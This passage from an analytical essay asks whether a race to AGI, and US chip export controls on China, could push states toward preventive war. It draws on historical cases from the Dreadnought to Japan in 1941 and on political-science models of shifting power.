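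The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to keep China behind. In late November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported signs that the restrictions were having more effect. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed new models because it lacked chips. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation. The article estimates that China's lag of three to six months could grow to about nine.

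If progress continued at its present pace, a nine-month lag would not leave China defenseless. But if Chinese leaders believe an intelligence explosion is coming, tighter controls give them reason to expect a larger gap when it arrives and a longer wait before they can close it. Both expectations make a preventive attack more attractive. Secrecy has the same effect, and it also leaves a frightened government unsure how far behind it is.

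Much depends on whether Chinese leaders expect to have good chips of their own before AGI arrives. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese chipmakers may catch up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese chips' specifications are improving, but the software for them is unstable and badly documented. A government that expects AGI in 15 years can treat the export controls as a temporary nuisance, while one that expects it in two would see them as shutting it out during the only period that matters.

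There is still a good case for controls because, as Amodei argues, a larger lead leaves more time to spend on safety. Qian repeatedly heard in Washington that stricter controls would make Americans more comfortable with slowing down. She doubts that any lead would ever feel large enough, and this is the best reply to the argument, because extra time reduces the danger only if the leader uses it for safety.

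Dropping the controls would not remove the fear of permanent defeat either. If China caught up or moved ahead, Washington would have that fear instead, and the United States has more means to act on it. Stokes's report already treats sabotage and bombing as options in that situation. Controls also limit how many copies of an AI system a rival can run, even if it stole the system, so any attack that relied on AI would be less dangerous.

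So far Chinese companies have gotten around the controls by renting chips abroad and smuggling others into China. DeepSeek is also adapting its software to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. These efforts suggest that the companies don't think the race is already lost.

Whether controls are worth their risk depends on how much they raise the chance of a catastrophic war and how much they reduce the chance of losing control over AI by giving the leader more time. Nobody has measured either effect. If controls raised the chance of war from 1 to 3 percent and reduced the chance of an equally terrible loss of control from 10 to 7 percent, they would make the world slightly safer overall. If they raised the chance of war to 5 percent instead, they would make the world more dangerous.

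The timing of chip export controls may matter as much as their strictness. If the United States tightens them years before any breakthrough, China has time to build its own chip industry and can reasonably hope to catch up. A sudden cut-off while AI progress is visibly accelerating would be far more provocative, because Chinese leaders would see the gap growing just as they lost their means of closing it.

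## Earlier technologies that were expected to give lasting dominance

People have often expected a new technology to put one country far ahead for good. If they were usually wrong, governments have some reason to doubt the same claim about AGI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", but the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years.

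The table covers five technologies that people expected to decide wars or overturn the balance of power. The lead is the time before the nearest rival had its own version.

| Technology | Expectation | Lead | Reaction, including talk of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Admiral Fisher: the ship had made Germany's battle fleet useless | 34 months | Germany built its own; Fisher wanted Britain to seize the German fleet |
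| Strategic bomber, 1920s–30s | Giulio Douhet: bombing cities would win wars quickly; Stanley Baldwin: nothing could stop the bombers | None, since several powers had them | Britain sought limits on bombers, then built fighters and radar |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | General Groves: a monopoly of up to 20 years | 49 months | The Soviet Union built its own in secret; some Western intellectuals favoured threatening or launching a first strike |
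| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Supporters: the Soviet Union must not get it first | 9 or 36 months, depending on the definition | The Soviet Union built its own; the US government considered preventive war and rejected it |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 | President Reagan: nuclear weapons would become obsolete | No working shield | The Soviet Union fought it in arms talks and planned countermeasures |

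### HMS *Dreadnought* and the German fear of attack

The Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with more heavy guns than any before it, on 2 December 1906. Fisher, the navy's professional head, had championed the design. He told King Edward VII in a 1907 letter, reprinted in his *Memories* (1919), that the ship had "paralysed" Germany. He wrote that the German navy now thought its existing battle fleet useless, but could not build bigger ships without spending £12.5 million to widen the Kiel Canal and dredge its harbours.

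Any paralysis was over by the time he wrote. Germany began building its first dreadnought, SMS *Nassau*, on 22 July 1907 and commissioned it on 1 October 1909. The new design had also reduced the value of Britain's older battleships, the ships in which its lead was largest. In 1909 rumours that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding caused a panic in Britain, and the government agreed to a large building programme.

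Fisher later remembered Britain's lead in dreadnoughts as bigger than it was. In 1919 he wrote that Britain had seven dreadnoughts ready for battle in May 1907, when only *Dreadnought* itself was in service. In his 1907 letter, he had counted ships "built and building".

Admiral John Fisher wanted to exploit Britain's naval superiority even before HMS Dreadnought was built. In late 1904 he reportedly told the King that the fleet should seize the German ships at Kiel, and the King replied that he must be mad. Fisher says he urged the idea again a few years later. He called it "Copenhagening" the German fleet, after Nelson's attack on the Danes in 1801. Nobody has found a study of such an attack in the Admiralty's records. Fisher may mainly have wanted the Germans to hear about the idea, since he told the story to a journalist he hardly knew.

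The Germans already feared a surprise British attack. Steinberg's *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966) examines their claim that Britain would strike without warning, as it had in 1807, when it attacked neutral Denmark to keep the Danish fleet out of French hands. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016) describes the fear as a regular theme of German popular culture. The fear was just as strong in the government. In December 1904 Chancellor Bülow wrote that the Kaiser and his responsible military advisers had believed a sudden British attack was coming. The Kaiser had his staffs plan to seize Danish territory at the start of a war to keep the Royal Navy out of the Baltic, although this would violate Denmark's neutrality.

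German writers also used the story of Copenhagen to argue for a fleet so strong that Britain would not dare attack it. Talk of a preventive attack thus encouraged the shipbuilding that Fisher wanted to stop, much as fear and arms racing fed each other in the cases described earlier.

Britain, which had the stronger navy, talked of striking first. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a leading state is more likely to attack than one that is behind. Some German leaders wanted a war during the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, but the Kaiser resisted, partly because his navy was too weak to face Britain's.

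Fisher never gave up on the idea. In 1919 he wanted Britain and the United States to tell every other navy that they would attack it at once if it built more ships. Such a threat could have made a temporary lead permanent, but only if the two countries were willing to fight whenever another country tested it.

### Bombers

The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers would decide future wars by attacking cities until civilians demanded peace. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister then serving in the cabinet, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

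Both men claimed that attack would beat defence, not that one country would gain lasting dominance, since every major power could build bombers. An advantage for the attacker gives each side a motive to strike first, as with Fearon's gunslingers. Yet fear of bombers mostly made Britain cautious. Its government explored limits on bombers at the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, then invested heavily in fighters and radar.

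Less than eight years after Baldwin's speech, British fighters guided by radar defeated Germany's daylight bombing campaign. Bombers still got through at night, and later in the war they destroyed large parts of many German and Japanese cities. Baldwin was therefore partly right about defence. Douhet was wrong to expect quick victories, since Germany fought on for years under heavy bombing until Allied armies overran it.

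### General Groves's 20 years

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, estimated in 1945 how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he said seven to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviets, working in complete secrecy, would probably need 15 to 20. President Truman thought they would never succeed, according to War on the Rocks.

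The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test.

Some people with less secret information came closer. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, which meant 1951. An intelligence estimate of October 1946, described in the CIA's account of its own failure, put the Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Analysts hardly changed that forecast over the next three years. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The National Security Archive notes that the agency's director said afterwards that it had been wrong by only a few months. That is true only if the error is counted from mid-1950, the earliest date in the forecasts.

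Groves's secret knowledge helped mislead him. He knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but he didn't know that uranium was fairly plentiful. He also doubted that the Soviet Union's war-damaged industry could build a bomb. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but underestimated Stalin's willingness to force the whole economy to overcome them. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project, although he knew more about them than other forecasters did.

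Staff at leading AI companies might make a similar mistake, because they know best how hard their own work was. Gordin points out that Groves had an easier question than anyone forecasting AGI, since he faced one rival and already understood how the weapon worked. He also notes that no later country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. Copying helped the Soviet Union avoid dead ends, but it still had to build an entire industry.

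Groves's overestimate of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last may have made a preventive attack less likely, because a government that expects to be ahead for 20 years has little reason to hurry. Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike during the monopoly. Their argument would have been harder to dismiss if Truman had known that the monopoly would last only four years.

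Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Gordin explains that before 1949 they hinted that they already had the bomb, to deter one. After their first test that year they kept quiet, because they did not yet have a stockpile and the news might provoke the United States to strike. A lagging state can therefore be in greatest danger just as it catches up. Burr says the loss of the American nuclear monopoly helped to prompt NSC 68, a US policy paper of April 1950 that called for huge military spending. NSC 68 also considered and rejected a deliberate war against the Soviet Union.

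The 49-month figure also understates the American lead, because the Soviet Union still had to build up a stockpile after its first test. Under the 1946 estimate, that could take until 1956. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, for some time after 1949. If so, the lead that mattered to a frightened government lasted considerably longer than the monopoly, though it was not permanent.

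### The hydrogen bomb and the missile shield

Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. Supporters such as the physicist Edward Teller argued mainly that the Soviet Union might build it first and gain dominance, and less that it would make the United States dominant.

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion nine months later, on 12 August 1953, and a true two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955. Bostrom counts a lag of 36 months, which fits the 1955 test, although his table gives the year of the Soviet bomb as 1953. The first American device was far too heavy to use as a weapon, whereas an aircraft could carry the Soviet bomb of 1953, so by that standard the Soviet Union could claim to have been ahead. Arguments over who has reached AGI first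 could be just as hard to settle, because people define AGI differently.

President Eisenhower's government considered preventive war during these years but had ruled it out in official policy by early 1955. Again, the country considering an attack had the larger arsenal.

The Strategic Defense Initiative is the closest parallel to the fear that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to disarm his country by removing its ability to retaliate.

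The Soviet government responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, with diplomacy and countermeasures. Its scientists recommended extra missiles and decoys, which would cost far less than the shield. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, talks on deep cuts in nuclear weapons stalled over SDI, even though Reagan offered to share the technology. But in December 1987 the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles without winning any limits on SDI. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, and in 1993 it replaced the programme with a more modest one.

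There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders considered attacking the United States to stop SDI. This supports the view that a nuclear-armed state will usually hold back, even when it sees its deterrent at risk. But the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many years to prepare and a cheap way to counter SDI. A state that expected an AI system to find its submarines within months might have the warheads but neither the time nor a cheap countermeasure.

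### How short the leads were

Bostrom compares six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop. Besides the two bombs, he lists how far the second superpower lagged behind the first in launching satellites (about four months), putting a person in space (one month), and developing intercontinental missiles (four months) and missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads (60 months). The median lag across all six is 20 months. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* gives a similar range for technology today, saying that leads of about four months to three years are reasonably common.

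In the earlier illustration, domination would have to last about 12 years to justify a non-nuclear war. Even the longest of Bostrom's lags is less than half that long.

Bostrom's figures measure only the gap to the nearest follower. China tested an atomic bomb 19 years after the United States, and his table has it fielding missiles with several warheads 37 years after. If the United States had dominated China for those 19 years, war would have been worthwhile in the illustration for leaders who were at least 75 percent sure the domination was coming. But China fought American forces to a stalemate in Korea more than a decade before its first nuclear test, so even a long lead in a weapon does not necessarily give control over other countries.

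The choice of examples also makes forecasts of dominance look less accurate than they may be. Writers remember the bomber and SDI because the claims were dramatic and the outcome was disappointing, while forecasts that came true make duller stories. Bostrom's list also leaves out races in which the follower gave up, such as the race to the Moon. The United States landed people there in 1969, and no other country has done so since.

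Five failed forecasts would not prove much even if the cases were a random sample. If three in ten forecasts of dominance came true, five chosen at random would all fail about 17 percent of the time. These five also aren't independent, because three concern nuclear weapons and the same two rivals. They are a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of lasting dominance, but they don't show that such dominance is impossible.

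These cases show more clearly that such expectations can change policy even when they are wrong. Germany planned to invade Denmark, Britain planned its air defences around a bombing campaign that many people expected to end a war quickly, and plans for a missile shield that was never built delayed cuts in existing weapons.

### Industrialisation as the better comparison

The most serious objection to this record is that each case concerns a single weapon or type of weapon, while AGI might speed up invention of every kind. By the time a rival had copied one of the leader's weapons, the leader would then have a better one.

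In Bostrom's example of how a short lead could become decisive, an AI takes nine months to go from human-level ability to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival got to the self-improvement point. Six months is well within the normal range for technology races, so if progress accelerates that much, the short leads of the past give little reason to expect that an AI lead would not be decisive.

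Bostrom also questions the assumption that followers can always copy the leader. He compares a technological follower to a racing cyclist who shelters from the wind behind the leader. A follower that drops too far back loses this advantage, because the leader's newest methods depend on tools and knowledge that the follower lacks.

Industrialisation may be a better guide to AI than any weapon. Kokotajlo (2019) describes a common argument that AI will spread as the Industrial Revolution did, through trade and theft among many competitors, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage. That is broadly what happened among the countries that industrialised early. Britain tried to keep its lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Other countries copied its methods anyway, and by 1900 both the United States and Germany made more steel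 than Britain.

A small group of industrialised states came to dominate most of the countries that did not industrialise, though no single state dominated all the others. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42 and took Hong Kong, which it kept until 1997. European states ruled most of Africa and much of Asia for generations.

Domination on that timescale would give a lagging state almost as much reason to fight as permanent domination. In the illustration, a non-nuclear war would be worthwhile once leaders thought 40 years of domination was at least 54 percent likely. For permanent domination, the threshold would be 47 percent.

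Much therefore depends on whether a lagging state resembles nineteenth-century Germany or Qing China. China today looks much more like Germany did, with its own large AI companies and models only months behind the leaders'. Countries with no frontier AI industry are closer to Qing China, and are the least able to attack the leaders even though they may have the most reason to fear them.

A country that industrialised late could still catch up. Japan began modernising after 1868 and beat Russia in a major war in 1905, 37 years later. If AI made everything happen ten times faster, the same recovery would take less than four years, about as long as the American nuclear monopoly. Faster progress would shorten the time a follower needs to catch up as well as the time a leader needs to pull ahead. The industrial comparison supports expecting lasting dominance only if the leader can stop others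 from following. Britain tried to do this with export bans and failed.

Industrialisation is weak evidence about whether states attack when they expect a rival to gain lasting dominance, because few rulers outside Europe saw it coming. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor told a British embassy that China had no need of Britain's manufactures. By the time his successors understood the danger, they were too weak to remove it by force. People mostly overestimated the battleship, the bomber and the missile shield, while industrialisation, which did give some states dominance for generations, caused far less alarm among those who would lose by it.

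## Windows seen by Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Unlike most rulers who lost power to industrial states, German leaders in 1914 and Japanese leaders in 1941 expected a rival to overtake them. They could say roughly when, and they went to war. Both governments thought waiting would weaken their position, as a lagging state might in a race for AGI, though neither feared a single decisive technology.

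### Germany and the year 1917

The German army planned to defeat France before turning to Russia, because Russia would need weeks to bring its much larger army to the frontier. By 1914 Russia was reducing that delay. Its "Great Programme" would enlarge the peacetime army by more than a third by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. German officers could therefore identify 1917 as the year their plan might stop working.

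Kaiser Wilhelm II met the heads of his army and navy on 8 December 1912, after hearing that Britain would probably support France in a European war. According to a record published by GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said he considered war "inevitable—the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz wanted to put off a major war for a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany was short of money.

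In June 1914, a year and a half after that meeting, Germany finished widening the Kiel Canal for its new battleships and a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne. Some historians think the meeting set a date for war. The timing is striking, but it is weak evidence because the chancellor was not at the meeting and Berlin did not plan the assassination. The admiral who recorded the meeting wrote that its result was practically nil.

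Moltke raised the matter again in May 1914, when he told his Austrian counterpart, Conrad, that Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. A few weeks later he told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance. Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* describes how the idea spread from the generals to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, several diplomats and the Kaiser, who repeated it to the banker Max Warburg on 21 June. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, contrasts Moltke's position with that of the Kaiser and the political leadership. Both accounts may be right, because the Kaiser often changed his mind.

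Most of the evidence for Bethmann Hollweg's fears is second-hand. His adviser Kurt Riezler wrote in his diary in July 1914 that the chancellor thought the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. Historians disagree about whether Riezler rewrote those pages later. In 1918, when he had good reason to share the blame with the generals, Bethmann Hollweg reportedly told a liberal politician that the war had been preventive in a sense, because the generals had said that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

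### What historians disagree about

Most historians agree that German leaders worried about Russia's growth, but they disagree about how much this worry contributed to the war. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted a war, both to dominate Europe and to defeat their enemies before they became too strong. The political scientist Dale Copeland puts more weight on fear, arguing in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power expects a steep decline. He thinks Bethmann Hollweg steered Russia into mobilising first so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves.

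Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely, across governments in Vienna, St Petersburg, Paris, London and Belgrade that all took risks without seeing where they led. Other historians stress Germany's fear of losing Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally among the great powers, if Berlin did not support it against Serbia.

The forecast that Russia would not be ready until 1917 does not settle this dispute, because German leaders could conclude from it either that 1914 was a good time to fight or that Russia would back down. Jagow thought Russia would probably back down. On 18 July he told the German ambassador in London that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came, because in a few years Russia would be able to crush Germany. On the night of 29 July Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria to accept mediation,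 which suggests he hoped to avoid a general war. Copeland thinks he was only trying to make Russia look responsible for the war.

The army was more consistent. Also on 29 July, Moltke pressed the chancellor to prepare for a two-front war he considered unavoidable (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). Lambi, in *Epilogue*, writes that the army saw the crisis as the opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. Its officers thought that the Russian army lacked confidence, that French morale and training were weak while France moved from two to three years of service, and that Germany had better howitzers and rifles. They were therefore drawn to war by Germany's present advantages as well as by fear of losing them.

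The fear of decline probably made German leaders accept a risk of war they would otherwise have avoided, but it did not make them attack at the first chance. Moltke wanted war in 1912, but Germany stayed at peace for another 19 months. This fits Fearon's view that preventive motives more often make a government take risks in a crisis with other causes.

Moltke's belief that war was inevitable mattered as much as his forecast of Russian strength. Suppose peace is worth 50 to a state, war now 30, and a later war, fought from a weaker position, only 15. If leaders think there is an even chance of war later, they should wait, because waiting is worth 32.5. They should attack only if they think a later war is more than about 57 percent likely. If they are certain of a later war, even a tiny decline in their position justifies attacking now, because they no longer think they can choose peace.

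### Whether Germany was really declining

Nobody can know whether Russia would have met its targets for 1917, because the war interrupted its programme and that year's revolutions destroyed its army. The German forecast was reasonable within its limits. But Germany made more than three times as much steel as Russia in 1913, and it called up a much smaller share of its young men than France did. Moltke wanted to conscript every fit man, but money, parliamentary politics and the officers' own doubts about a mass army had held expansion back. Part of the decline therefore resulted from choices Germany could have changed.

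German leaders also overestimated how dangerous decline would be. In August and September 1914 one German army defeated the two Russian armies that had invaded East Prussia, and in the west German trenches held off larger Allied forces for almost four years. Van Evera's argument about strong defences applies here, because even a much larger Russian army might not have been able to conquer Germany. Germany therefore had less reason to fear 1917 than its generals thought.

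### Japan, American ships and American oil

Japan had been at war in China since 1937. It depended on the United States for most of its oil. The United States opposed the war and wanted Japan to stay out of South-East Asia.

In July 1940, a month after France fell to Germany, the U.S. Congress authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships, including 385,000 tons of capital ships and 200,000 tons of aircraft carriers. The addition equalled 70 percent of the navy the United States already had or was planning. Time's 1940 report *NAVY* attributes the expansion to Hitler, but Japanese admirals had to plan for the same ships.

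*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) gives the Japanese navy's forecast of its tonnage as a share of the American total. The table shows this forecast alongside the larger ships that American yards were already due to finish before the new law added more.

| Year | Japanese tonnage as a share of American | Larger American ships due that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | 2 battleships |
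| 1942 | 65% | 1 aircraft carrier, 4 cruisers |
| 1943 | 50% | 6 battleships, 10 cruisers |
| 1944 | 30% | 2 battleships, 3 aircraft carriers, 7 cruisers |

The 70 percent figure includes American ships in the Atlantic. In the Pacific alone, Japan was ahead in December 1941, with ten aircraft carriers to three and ten battleships to eight.

Oil made the problem much more urgent. Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. On 26 July 1941, after Japan moved to occupy southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. He meant to keep selling Japan some oil, because he thought a complete embargo might provoke an attack on the Dutch East Indies, the only other convenient supplier that could meet Japan's needs. But officials in the State and Treasury departments refused every licence and payment Japan requested, which turned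 the freeze into a full embargo. Roosevelt found out in August and did not reverse it.

Japan's oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a major war. In September the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, said they would run out in the summer of 1942, even with strict rationing of civilians. In November Prime Minister Hideki Tojo said the armed forces would have no oil in two years. On either forecast, the new American fleet would be completed long after Japan had lost the ability to fight.

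The embargo lowered s, the value of the present situation, in the earlier inequality. With s = 50, w = 30, d = 5 and the same yearly discount factor of 0.95, attacking was better than waiting only if the chance of permanent domination exceeded 20 ÷ (0.95 × 45), or about 47 percent. If an embargo cuts s to 35, this threshold falls to 5 ÷ (0.95 × 30), or about 18 percent. If it cuts s below 30, war is better than waiting even for leaders who see no chance that the rival will dominate them.

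American restrictions on chip exports to China threaten China's existing power less than the 1941 oil embargo threatened Japan's. Japan's warships could not sail without oil. A country that cannot buy the best AI chips may fall behind in future, but its factories, ships and missiles still work.

### The conferences of 1941

Japan's leaders made their main decisions at imperial conferences, where ministers and military chiefs presented an agreed policy to the Emperor. They took the most dangerous step on 2 July, before the embargo, when a conference approved the occupation of southern Indochina and declared that the possibility of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. The embargo was partly a response to that occupation, so Japan went to war to escape an emergency it had helped create.

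On 6 September the army and navy chiefs of staff admitted that a war with the United States would probably be long, but argued for fighting soon because Japan's position was getting worse. A paper prepared for the Emperor described the conflict as historically inevitable and warned that if Japan gave way, the Americans would demand more and more until the empire lay "prostrate" at their feet.

*The 7th Imperial Conference*, a commentary from JACAR, Japan's official historical archive, describes the meeting of 5 November, which approved two offers to the United States. Japan would present the second, which contained more concessions, if the Americans rejected the first. The leaders had also agreed to go to war in early December if diplomacy failed.

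On 26 November the United States asked Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. Tojo says in *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo* that everyone at the meeting in Tokyo was "dumbfounded" by the severity of the proposal. The carriers bound for Hawaii had already sailed, but Tokyo could still have recalled them. A conference on 1 December formally decided on war, according to JACAR's *The 8th Imperial Conference*.

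According to ibiblio's *Appendix No 4*, Tojo also told a group of senior statesmen that without war "Japan's existence as a nation would be threatened". Two admirals who had served as prime minister, Yonai and Okada, feared that Japan would run out of supplies, but nobody proposed a remedy. Tojo gave this account while on trial for waging aggressive war, so he had a strong motive to describe the war as self-defence. The September paper is better evidence because officials wrote it before the attack for use within the government.

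### Whether Japanese leaders knew the odds

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in a passage that Record quotes, argues that Japanese leaders consciously weighed "two repugnant alternatives" in a long and agonising debate before attacking Pearl Harbor. They could give up most of their empire and depend on American goodwill, or fight an enemy with about ten times their industrial strength. On this reading they chose war as the lesser evil. Many Americans, by contrast, thought the attack was mad, and some psychologists see it as a gamble to avoid a certain loss.

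There is good evidence that Japan's leaders knew their chances were poor. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet and pressed for the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned in 1940 that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. The September paper admitted that Japan could hardly expect the United States to surrender, but expressed hope that Japanese victories or the fall of Britain would turn the American public against the war.

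That hope was the weakest part of the calculation, and Japan's leaders examined it least. Record finds that they refused to discuss openly what would happen if they lost. The army had never assessed the United States as an enemy and left that problem to the navy. Many officers also believed Americans were too comfortable and divided to fight a long war.

Japan's leaders also never properly considered seizing the Dutch and British colonies, with their oil, tin and rubber, without attacking any American territory. Roosevelt was worried about this. In August 1941 the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote, and he did not know how he would persuade Congress to fight for European colonies. The Japanese navy insisted that Britain and the United States were inseparable, and that an untouched American fleet would threaten the whole operation. Japan's leaders may have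 chosen sensibly between the two options they discussed while missing a better one.

### What the two governments feared

Japan was right to expect its power to decline relative to that of the United States. In 1941 Japan produced 3,200 combat aircraft and the United States 1,400, but in 1944 Japan produced 8,300 and the United States 37,500. Japan's preventive attack helped cause the growth in US production by immediately ending American opposition to the war, and so made Japan's relative decline steeper.

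Moltke expected Germany to lose a later war and, with it, its place among the great powers, but he did not predict that Russia would rule Germany forever. Japanese leaders came closer to expecting permanent subjection. Tojo feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years. Others saw no reason why the Americans would stop at China and not also demand Manchuria, Korea and Taiwan. The same commitment problem made Finland refuse to give up its islands in 1939.

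But the leaders who spoke of Japan's survival mostly meant its survival as an empire and a great power. Nobody in Washington was proposing to occupy Japan or destroy its people. About 3 million Japanese died in the war that followed, and Japan lost its empire anyway. It later became one of the world's richest countries under American protection. The settlement Japan rejected in 1941 would have differed from the postwar one, and nobody could have foreseen the later prosperity, but Japan's leaders seem to have badly underestimated d, the value of life under a dominant rival. The generals and admirals who made that estimate also had more to lose from giving up the empire than ordinary Japanese did.

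In *Preventive War*, Levy reduces the preventive motive to "better now than later" and treats the particular dispute between two states as secondary to the shift in power. That describes Moltke well, since he wanted to fight Russia whatever the dispute, but it fits Japan less well. If Japan and the United States had reached a deal on oil and China, Japan would still have faced a much larger American navy but would have had far less reason to fight in 1941.

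### Governments that saw a window and waited

Both of these cases ended in war, so studying them alone makes the danger look greater than it is. If 20 governments saw a closing window and two attacked, a historian who studied only those two would conclude that closing windows always lead to war.

Britain and France faced a closing window in the 1930s and did not attack. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, and a year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had promised by treaty to keep demilitarised. France still had the stronger army, and both governments could see that Germany was growing more powerful. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy conclude that French leaders understood the danger but would not act without Britain. British leaders thought their forces were still too weak but would be stronger by the end of the decade, after rearmament, so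 they made concessions to buy time.

A government that sees itself falling behind may therefore still have reason to wait if it expects to recover. Britain used its years of waiting to build the fighters and radar that defended it in 1940. The delay also gave Germany time to build the army that conquered France, so an earlier war might have been much less destructive. Cases in which governments held back show that preventive war is less common than the theory might suggest, but not that waiting was always right.

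British leaders were also unsure what Hitler wanted. *Hedging for Better Bets* uses a formal model to show why such uncertainty matters. If a declining state takes limited steps to contain a rising one, a hostile rising state finds it harder to gain by pretending to be friendly, so real cooperation becomes more convincing. In the model, the declining state then has no reason to start a preventive war, even during a large power shift, unless it knows that the two states' goals are incompatible. In September 1941, Japan's leaders told their Emperor that Japan's goals were incompatible with those of the United States.

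The United States also held back from attacking China's nuclear programme. In the early 1960s President Kennedy's officials studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb and asked whether the Soviet Union might help. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

### What comparative studies find

Studies that cover many pairs of states, including those that stayed at peace, avoid selecting only cases that ended in war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* uses a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, as a measure of what leaders expected, and tests whether these forecasts help to predict war. It finds that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

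This is the best general evidence that expected shifts in power are dangerous. But the forecasts come from a statistical model, and leaders may have expected something different. British and French leaders, for example, drew different conclusions from the same German rearmament. War is also rare, so a large relative increase can leave the risk low. If the chance of war between two states were one in 1,000 each year, doubling it would make it only one in 500.

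*Peaceful Uncertainty* helps explain why so many shifts in power pass without war. In standard models, states know in advance how power will shift. In the paper's model, they have to estimate the change from past and present strength, which they know may be a poor guide. Shifting power can still cause war, but less often than in the standard models. A government that has just seen its rival make a sudden gain may reasonably doubt that the gain will last. Moltke had less reason for such doubt because the Russian programme had a schedule, but governments forecasting AGI have no such schedule.

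In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) emphasize uncertainty about what a rival is doing. A state that can arm in secret may hope to finish before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion. Monteiro points out that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming.

Suppose an attack would do the attacker 10 units of harm, the rival's new weapons would do it 100, and the attacker has only unclear evidence of a weapons programme. An attack with a 20 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the programme is at least 50 percent likely to exist. With an 80 percent chance of success, a probability of 12.5 percent is enough. An attacker acting at that threshold would be wrong about the programme seven times out of eight. Better means of sabotage could therefore make attacks on harmless AI projects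 more common.

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 don't fit Debs and Monteiro's expectation that rivals will stay at peace when they can see each other's military investment. German officers knew the outline of the Russian programme, and the American naval expansion was set out in a public law. Russia and the United States went ahead with their buildups anyway. American officials misread Japan's willingness to fight. Dean Acheson, who helped turn the asset freeze into an embargo, thought no rational Japanese could expect an attack to bring anything but disaster. Openness about weapons is therefore not enough to prevent war if the stronger side does not believe the weaker one would attack.

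The political scientist Rachel Whitlark uses archives and interviews to compare how individual American presidents and Israeli prime ministers responded to other countries' nuclear programmes. She argues that leaders are likelier to consider force if they came to office believing that the spread of nuclear weapons is very dangerous and that the particular adversary would be hard to deter. Kennedy considered attacking China's programme more seriously than Johnson did. She studied few leaders, and other things changed between the two presidencies, so this is weaker evidence of a general pattern than a large statistical study would be. Her work does suggest that a change of leader could alter the risk of a preventive attack on AI without any change in the technology.

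### Nuclear-armed states

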